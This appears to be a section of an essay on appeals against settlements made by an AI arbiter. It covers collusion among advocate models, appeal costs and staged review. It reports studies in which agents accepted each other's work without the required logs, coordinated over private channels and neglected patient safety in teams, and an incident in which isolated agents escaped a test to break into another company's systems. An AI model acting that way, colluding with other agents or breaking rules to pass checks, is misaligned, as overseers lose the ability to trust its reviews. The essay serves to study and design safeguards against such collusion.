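Justia's *In Re: Bluetooth Headset Product Liability Litig.* (2011) describes a settlement with buyers who said the makers of Bluetooth headsets had hidden a risk of hearing loss. It set aside $100,000 for charity and up to $800,000 for the buyers' lawyers, but nothing for the buyers' economic losses. Some buyers objected and appealed. According to Willamette Law Online's (2011) summary of the appeal ruling, a judge has an independent duty to guard against collusion when the parties to a class action agree to settle.

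Judges can rarely observe collusion directly, so they look for warning signs. Impact Fund's *Ninth Circuit Nixes "100% Natural" Wesson Oil Class Action Settlement* lists three that an appeals court found in a case about cooking oil. The lawyers got almost $7 million and their clients less than $1 million. The defendant, ConAgra, promised not to contest the lawyers' fee. If the court cut the fee, the savings would go back to ConAgra instead of to the clients. In a case against RadioShack that JD Supra describes, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a defendant will not ordinarily promise not to contest the fee unless it pays the clients less.

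These signs can also appear in an honest settlement. The parties in the cooking oil case had accepted terms proposed by a magistrate judge, according to the trial court's later *Order denying final approval*. In 2021 the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a washing machine settlement that contained both suspect clauses, because the trial judge had examined it closely enough.

An appeal institution could keep a similar list for advocate models. It might include an advocate suddenly withdrawing a strong objection, or two advocates raising far fewer objections against each other than against other opponents. Such signs should lead to a closer look rather than a finding of collusion.

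### Why very capable models might collude

Many researchers argue that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one, according to the engineer Eric Drexler, who disagrees. These researchers point to the systems' common origin, common interests and repeated dealings.

Models with a common origin can predict each other. Two copies of one model might both go easy on the arbiter without communicating, because each expects the other to reason as it does. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research by Aharon and colleagues which found that, when models cannot communicate, those from the same family more often make the same choice. This risk is a drawback of giving both firms identical advocates.

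The models may also share interests that their clients don't have. For example, both advocates might try to avoid rulings that would lead their developers to retrain them. If both do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, they have a reason to look for ways to cooperate, and people less capable than the models can't be sure they have blocked them all.

Repeated dealings let models punish a partner that breaks a deal. Suppose each advocate scores 1 point per appeal when both search fully and 3 when both go easy. An advocate that searches fully while the other goes easy scores 5, but after that neither ever goes easy again. Let δ be the chance, after each appeal, that the same two meet in another. Keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − δ) points in total, and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

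δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

These scores are invented, but the pattern is general. Two advocates with an 80% chance of meeting again would keep the deal, while two drawn at random from a large pool would break it because they are unlikely to meet again.

### Drexler's conditions, and a test with pricing agents

Drexler set out the opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts it. On this view, collusion is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed aims than among a few similar ones, especially if each handles single cases, has limited contact with the others, cannot watch their choices and knows little about their situation. It is also harder if one system that refuses to join can expose the rest. Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to want most of these conditions anyway, since varied critics find more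 faults.

Drexler claims only that some designs can prevent collusion, so an example of two models that collude doesn't refute the argument. An appeal with two advocates is still a hard case for the argument because only two models have to cooperate, though either advocate can break the collusion by reporting the error.

Keppo, Li and colleagues tested some of these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using AI agents that set prices for competing sellers. The agents could not send messages, but most could see their rivals' past prices. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

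| Competing sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims, information and basic design weakened collusion, as Drexler predicted. A difference in size did not weaken it, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and prices fell only with four or more sellers. So an institution can't assume that using a different model or adding one reviewer will prevent collusion. Blocking messages between the models isn't enough either if they can see each other's choices.

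Sellers who collude can all gain at their customers' expense, but firms A and B are dividing a fixed 100 units, so two advocates that cared only about their clients' shares in this case could not both gain by colluding. The pricing results are therefore more relevant to advocates that meet repeatedly, or to an arbiter and a reviewer that both benefit when settlements are upheld.

### When models approve each other's work

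*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of agents whose job included checking each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent did a task, such as looking for a bug in a program, and then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rule allowed it to accept only if it had received its partner's complete work log. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

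The agents could not accept any work without breaking the rule, because a typical log had 3,000 to 17,000 characters and an agent could send only about 1,000. In the runs that Luo and colleagues analysed, the work was correct 87% of the time, and a verdict earned 10 points if it matched the truth. Accepting therefore earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting earned 1.3. The agents followed the rule at first and rejected the work, but after most rounds they learned that they had been wrong, and they came up with reasons not to follow it.

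This makes the colluding models look more like lax reviewers than conspirators. Cahyono ran a similar experiment with three models and found that only 9 of 45 colluding pairs had begun with an explicit agreement. In a smaller test of one model, an auditor asked agents that were approving each other's work whether the complete log had arrived. The partner would lose 10 points if an agent said no, but none of the 60 answers was a lie. The agents also rarely accepted work that their partner had admitted might be wrong.

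Lax review can still defeat an appeal, and the incentive for it grows as the arbiter improves. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for each right verdict and loses 1 for each correct settlement it rejects. Luo and colleagues derive how many points it must lose for approving a wrong settlement before blind approval is no longer worthwhile. This penalty is about 12 points if the work under review is right 87% of the time. By the same formula, it is 97 points for an arbiter that is right 98% of the time.

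### Does the habit go away?

Cahyono saved each of the 45 pairs' histories once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then continued it under different conditions. The study included 1,325 runs in total. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log over the next five rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
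| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The habit often outlasted the reward that created it. Replacing one agent after the reward stopped ended mutual approval only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, newcomers often learned to accept, although two fresh DeepSeek agents learned to do so just as fast without an experienced partner. Cahyono followed only pairs that formed the habit within ten rounds, so the habit may be less persistent than these results suggest.

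Cahyono found that lifting the message limit worked better than penalties. A 10-point fine for each unverified approval had little effect, and a message explaining the fine sharply reduced mutual approval in only one of the three models. Once complete logs could get through, agents in the habit of approving each other's work unverified read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

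### What models do with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing collusion that compares what agents say with what they do. Groups of agents divided up work in simulated workplaces, and in some runs two of them had a private channel but were not told to collude. Across 19 models, an AI judge rated the pair's conversation about half a point more collusive on a scale from 0 to 5, but the pair gained no detectable advantage over the other agents.

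Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often don't follow through. Some of the half point may just reflect teamwork, since one private message they print only divides up tasks to avoid duplication. But the private pair did gain an advantage in a larger test of one model, which the researchers chose because it had shown a large effect. An institution could therefore accuse innocent advocates if it read only the messages, or miss a model that does collude if it looked only at average results.

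Luo and colleagues also describe a more serious incident from July 2026. Agents that were supposed to be isolated in an internal OpenAI security test made contact and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that the agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks that could not be solved. The agents in Shi and colleagues' experiment also faced a demand they had no legitimate way to meet, but they responded by approving work too easily.

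### Safeguards for an appeal

A reviewer needs a standard it can meet. If the rules require it to verify all ten thousand terms but give it time for only fifty, it will learn to approve the rest unread. Requiring it to reject whatever it can't verify would be worse. After Luo and colleagues trained a model to follow the log rule, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, but the trained agents also rejected correct work in about 82% of their verdicts, as the rule demanded. A reviewer that did this in an appeal would overturn most correct settlements. The reviewer should therefore be able to report that it could not check a point, which would leave the settlement in place and pass the point to someone who can check it.

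Rewards should depend on evidence. Luo and colleagues' training gave 1 point for a correct verdict based on the complete log, 0 for rejecting without it, and −1 for accepting without it. Even with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. Advocates could similarly earn a reward for each error the judge confirms. In the earlier example, if this raised the score for breaking the deal from 5 to 9, the advocates would keep the deal only if their chance of meeting again was at least 75%. Drawing opponents at random from a large pool would keep the chance well below that.

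Each appeal should also start with fresh instances of the models, which have no memory of earlier cases. In Cahyono's tests, newcomers always began by rejecting unverified work, even when their partner habitually accepted it. The models would lose useful experience, but the institution could give them written precedents that both firms can read. A fresh instance still keeps what it learned in training. Training two advocates together may teach them what the judge accepts, but it also gives them the shared history that makes collusion easier.

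The models should communicate only on a record that both firms can read, even when a reviewer questions the arbiter. In one test by Nakamura and colleagues, the pair's advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4 when another model audited the private messages. A ban on private contact would do less to prevent collusion between copies of one model, which may be able to coordinate without such contact.

Finally, someone outside the appeal should look for what the advocates left out, as the headset buyers did when they objected to their own lawyers' settlement. The institution could assign a model that never works as an advocate to search a random sample of closed appeals. If it finds many misread letters that neither advocate raised, but both advocates reliably catch such errors when tested alone, a shared blind spot is an unlikely explanation. The institution would then have good reason to investigate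 the pair for collusion.

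## What an appeal costs, and how reviews can be staged

Equal advocates, planted errors and searches of closed appeals all cost money, and firm A stands to recover only 5 units. Suppose the joint venture is worth $10 million. One unit is then $100,000, and A's complaint is worth $500,000.

### What each design spends

The main cost of a human panel is its members' time. The American Arbitration Association (2026) sets arbitrators' pay in consumer cases at $300 an hour, and commercial arbitrators may well charge more. If three panel members each spent 40 hours on A's appeal at $300 an hour, they would cost $36,000, or 0.36 units. The Association designed its optional appeals to take about three months.

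Having an AI system write the first draft saves some of this time and money. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* projects a larger time saving, with a typical small case taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of roughly 40–50%. The Association says its figures come from early testing, so they are weak evidence about decided cases. The lower price also doesn't include an appeal. Under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a party can afterwards ask the human arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

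AI review is much cheaper than human review. Rao and Callison-Burch's language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two classifiers, but even the most expensive judge in their main runs cost only about $20 for some 5,000 verdicts. At that price, checking ten thousand terms once would cost about $41. Paying a person $300 an hour to spend one minute on each term would cost $50,000. The AI check could cost more for a settlement, because the verdicts concerned short texts such as essays and chatbot replies, while one term of a settlement may depend on hundreds of pages. Even at a hundred times the price, it would cost only about $4,000.

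The harm from disclosure is harder to estimate. A's advocate may need to see B's letters, and A could then learn what other companies offered B and use this in the next negotiation. The institution could let the advocate read the letters inside a sealed system and report only the faults it finds. But reporting a fault can itself reveal confidential information, for example if the fault is that the letter says 30.

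| Cost | Human panel | Rival AI reviewer | Advocate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | Most of the expense | Few, unless people confirm its findings | The judge's, if the judge is a person |
| Computing | Little | One full recomputation | Two searches with no fixed limit |
| Delay | Months | Hours or days | Depends mostly on the judge |
| New access to private information | Panel members | Perhaps a second AI developer | The other side's advocate |
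| Likely cause of false reversals | Members prefer their own judgment | The reviewer makes mistakes the arbiter did not | One side has the better advocate |

### What an appeal is worth

Five quantities determine whether an appeal is worth its cost. Let e be the chance that the settlement is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong settlement, and f the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one. L is the loss from a wrong settlement, and c is the cost of the appeal. The expected value of the appeal is

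e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × L − c

Suppose L is 5 units and the reviewer corrects 45% of wrong settlements but overturns 2% of correct ones. If 5% of appealed settlements are wrong, an appeal is worth 0.1125 − 0.095 = 0.0175 units, or $1,750, before its cost. If 40% are wrong, it is worth 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 units, or $84,000. After paying for the $36,000 panel, the net result would be a loss of $34,250 in the first case and a gain of $48,000 in the second.

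Ignoring the cost of review, the two terms balance when e = f/(d + f), which is about 4.3% here. An arbiter that is right 98% of the time has an error rate of only 2%, so reviewing its settlements at random would do more harm than good even if the review were free.

Reviewing a very accurate arbiter like this one is worthwhile mainly when the wronged parties are the ones who appeal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 settlements are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 would gain 17.5 units before costs. If only the 50 wronged parties and 75 parties with correct settlements appealed, the reviewer would correct just as many errors but risk overturning far fewer correct settlements. The gain would then be 105 units, from an eighth as many reviews.

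The formula leaves some things out. B gains the 5 units that A loses, so someone who cared only about the total might set L close to zero, although letting B keep the units would encourage other firms to inflate their figures. The threat of an appeal can also improve the first decision, as Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. When the threat prevents the error that would have led to an appeal, no one has to pay for one. An AI arbiter has no career to protect, but its developer might lose business over reversals. However, a developer that expects reviewers to catch errors may test the arbiter less.

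### Can a party tell that it has been wronged?

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the legal economist Steven Shavell built a theory of appeals on the idea that disappointed litigants often know something about whether the court made a mistake. Letting them decide when to appeal uses that knowledge, and the higher court has to hear only some of the cases. This can reduce errors more cheaply than improving every trial.

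A fee can strengthen the selection. With the rates above, a wronged party expects to gain 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 units from an appeal, and a party with a correct settlement expects to gain 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. If an appeal costs between those two amounts, only wronged parties will appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) shows that if the cost is too low, a fee can raise it into this range, and if it is too high, a subsidy can lower it.

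Edward Schwartz objected that the judges in Shavell's model draw no conclusion from the fact that somebody appealed. If the fee worked perfectly, every appeal would be justified, and a reviewer who knew this could reverse every appealed settlement without reading it. Everyone would then have a reason to appeal. Shavell replies that people would think it improper for a judge to give the appeal itself as a reason. An institution could also send the reviewer some settlements that nobody had appealed, without saying which they were.

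The theory works less well if the parties can't recognise an error. A knows whether the arbiter recorded A's figures correctly and whether A had a chance to answer B's evidence. But A may never have seen B's letter, can't easily judge a superhuman forecast, and would probably not notice a slight unfairness spread over ten thousand linked terms. Appeals about such matters would come from whoever was disappointed, and a correct settlement can disappoint a party too. In the extreme case, the settlements appealed would be no more likely to be wrong than settlements in general.

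Court statistics don't measure how well litigants recognise errors. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that US federal courts reverse about 20% of the decisions they have to review, while the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases, reverses over 70%. A 20% reversal rate doesn't show that the other 80% of appeals were unfounded. If 40% of appealed settlements were wrong, a reviewer with the rates above would miss more than half of the errors and overturn only 19% of the appealed settlements.

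AI tools could help a party decide whether to appeal. The American Arbitration Association already offers a Resolution Simulator, which, according to Quinn Emanuel, predicts an outcome from one party's submission. A could use a similar tool after the settlement. But a tool that had only A's documents couldn't take B's letter into account, and one prone to the same mistakes as the arbiter would discourage A from appealing when the arbiter had made them.

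### Why an adversarial audit gets expensive

In an adversarial audit, advocate models with opposed interests search the whole settlement for errors. If A's advocate searches ten thousand pages, B's advocate has to search them too, or it won't be able to respond to what A's advocate finds. Each side therefore tends to match the other's spending.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each side's chance of winning the 5 units equals its share of total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A's expected gain is 5x/(x + y) − x. When both sides choose their best response, each spends 1.25 units, or 2.5 in total. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both had spent a tenth as much. If 40% of appealed settlements were wrong, even a perfect review would be worth only 0.4 × 5 = 2 units, less than the two sides spent. The model assumes that only spending affects who wins. If the evidence counts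 for more, extra spending achieves less and both sides would probably spend less.

The search for errors also has no natural end. An advocate that has found nothing wrong in the first 9,000 terms of a 10,000-term settlement still has 1,000 to check. Some errors appear only when two terms are read together, and 10,000 terms make about 50 million pairs. People eventually stop searching because they run out of money or patience, but cheap computing makes both limits weaker.

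The judge may then be the bottleneck. If each of two advocates checks ten thousand terms and wrongly objects to 1% of them, the judge receives 200 mistaken objections. A panel of three that spent an hour on each would cost $180,000. With cross-examination, the judge reads very little, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one debater has to write out the whole computation.

### Fees, caps and who they keep out

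Appellants usually pay only part of what an appeal costs, so they appeal too often. In an example by Shavell, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000. The appeal is worthwhile for the appellant if the chance of success is above 16%, but for society only if it is above 40%. A $60,000 fee would raise the appellant's threshold to 40%.

Shavell acknowledges that large fees conflict with the idea that everyone should be able to appeal. A wronged party with $50,000 at stake would expect to gain $22,500 from an appeal at the 45% detection rate, so a $60,000 fee would deter it even if it were certain of the error. A fee set as a percentage of the disputed amount would be fairer. With the rates used here, and ignoring other costs, a fee between 2% and 45% would deter parties with correct settlements but not wronged ones. But a small dispute can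 take as long to review as a large one, so someone would have to subsidise small appeals.

Deposits mainly exclude parties short of cash. Under the American Arbitration Association's appeal rules, the appellant must pay the panel's expected fees in advance, and the appeal may end if it doesn't pay. A deposit that the appellant loses only if the appeal fails would be a better filter than a flat fee. A party with a correct settlement would lose it 98% of the time. But it would still be hard on wronged parties, who would lose it 55% of the time because the reviewer missed the error.

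A loser-pays rule could let B deter A from appealing. Under the same appeal rules, the panel can charge a losing appellant for the other side's reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees if a statute or the contract provides for them. Suppose B spends 4 units on its defence. A has a 55% chance of losing even if its complaint is right, so its expected bill is 2.2 units, which nearly cancels its expected gain of 2.25. A low limit on the costs B can recover would prevent this.

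Limiting what the parties submit saves the judge time but doesn't stop them from trying to outspend each other. The association limits each side's main brief to 30 double-spaced pages, but a party can still spend as much as it likes preparing it. A cap on the number of objections would hurt a party whose loss comes from many small errors. A lawyer writing on Mondaq warns that AI arbitration may favour well-financed parties that can afford to learn what the system responds to. Caps would do little to prevent that.

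Public funding or charging the richer side would help parties that can't pay. In the American Arbitration Association's consumer cases, the individual pays $225 to file, while the business pays at least $1,775 in filing and case management fees. Two firms of similar size could instead pay into a common fund. If 125 of every 1,000 settlements led to an appeal before a $36,000 panel, a charge of $4,500 per settlement would cover the panels. Making appeals free would attract more unfounded ones, so a small deposit might still be sensible.

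Random audits can reach parties that don't know they have been wronged. A single audit is unlikely to find an error, because few settlements in a random sample are wrong, but many audits together help estimate how often the arbiter is wrong. If 5% of settlements are wrong and the auditor catches 45% of the errors, 100 audits will reveal about two errors.

A single critique may give the most benefit for the computing it uses. In the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, one critique delivered most of the benefit of a full debate with less computing, because replies added little. Adding a critic in those pairings made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve wrong answers, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the same held for appeals, the detection rate would rise by up to 0.10. That would raise the value of an appeal by as much as $20,000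 when 40% of appealed settlements are wrong, but by no more than $2,500 when 5% are.

### Reviewing in stages

A cheap preliminary review can show which appeals are worth an expensive full review. Shavell supposes that a $20,000 preliminary review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. If the chance was initially 50%, going straight to a full appeal has an expected net value of $25,000. With preliminary review, the court proceeds only if the chance is 90%, which happens half the time and makes the full appeal worth $125,000. The expected net value is then $42,500 after the $20,000 cost of the preliminary review.

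With these numbers, the preliminary review is best when the initial chance of reversal is between 23% and 69%. Below that range no review is worthwhile, and above it the appellant should go straight to a full appeal. If an AI system could provide the same information at almost no cost, the range would widen to about 10% to 90%. Shavell argues that appellants should choose the route themselves, because they know something about their chances before the court has read anything. He found no legal system that gives them both options.

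Firm A's appeal could have three stages. First, a program and an inexpensive AI system would check the certificate, the logs and the figures copied from documents. If the arbiter recorded 40 and the letter says 30, the appeal could end within minutes. Otherwise, the advocates would argue the points still in dispute, such as what the letter implies about B's prospects. A human panel would handle what remained, for example by questioning the company that wrote the letter or making a value judgment the contract assigns to the panel. If 25 of 125 appeals reached the panel, its pay would total $900,000 instead of $4.5 million.

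The saving depends on letting the early stages end cases, which risks dismissing valid appeals. Suppose each stage recognises 80% of errors and dismisses any appeal in which it finds none. If the misses are independent, all three stages will recognise only 51% of errors, and appeals against the rest will be dismissed. If each stage instead passes on every case in which it finds no fault, the three together will catch over 99% of errors. But each stage could then also overturn a correct settlement, and a 2% chance of this at each stage gives a total chance of about 6%. The panel would also have to hear many more cases.

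Shared errors make the extra stages less useful. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a two-stage system in which a classifier decided the items it was confident about and left the rest to a language model. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, no such combination beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points, and more expensive language models did not raise that limit. A second stage improves accuracy only where it is right and the first is wrong, and the language models repeated most of the classifier's confident mistakes. Adding stages that read the same file is therefore mainly useful for saving money.

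### When each reviewer relies on the next

Dividing a review among several AI systems may also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

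With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For the two least capable models, the gap was about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a given team.

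The teams tested the complete sepsis program less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their assigned parts and left problems with the whole to others.

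Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it.

These agents were all Anthropic models, and they were building something together rather than reviewing someone else's work, but a staged appeal divides responsibility in a similar way. The first AI check may let a doubtful figure through because the advocates will argue about it, and the advocates may leave it for the panel. The panel may then look only at the questions sent to it, because the figure has already passed two stages. Corrections made at different stages can also conflict when terms depend on each other, much as a partial annulment can unbalance a settlement.

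The institution could therefore make one reviewer responsible for the whole final settlement. This reviewer would recompute the settlement with every correction included, and could reopen any point before the settlement took effect. To test the arrangement, the institution could plant errors that each stage might reasonably leave for another stage to catch, and count how many reach the final settlement.
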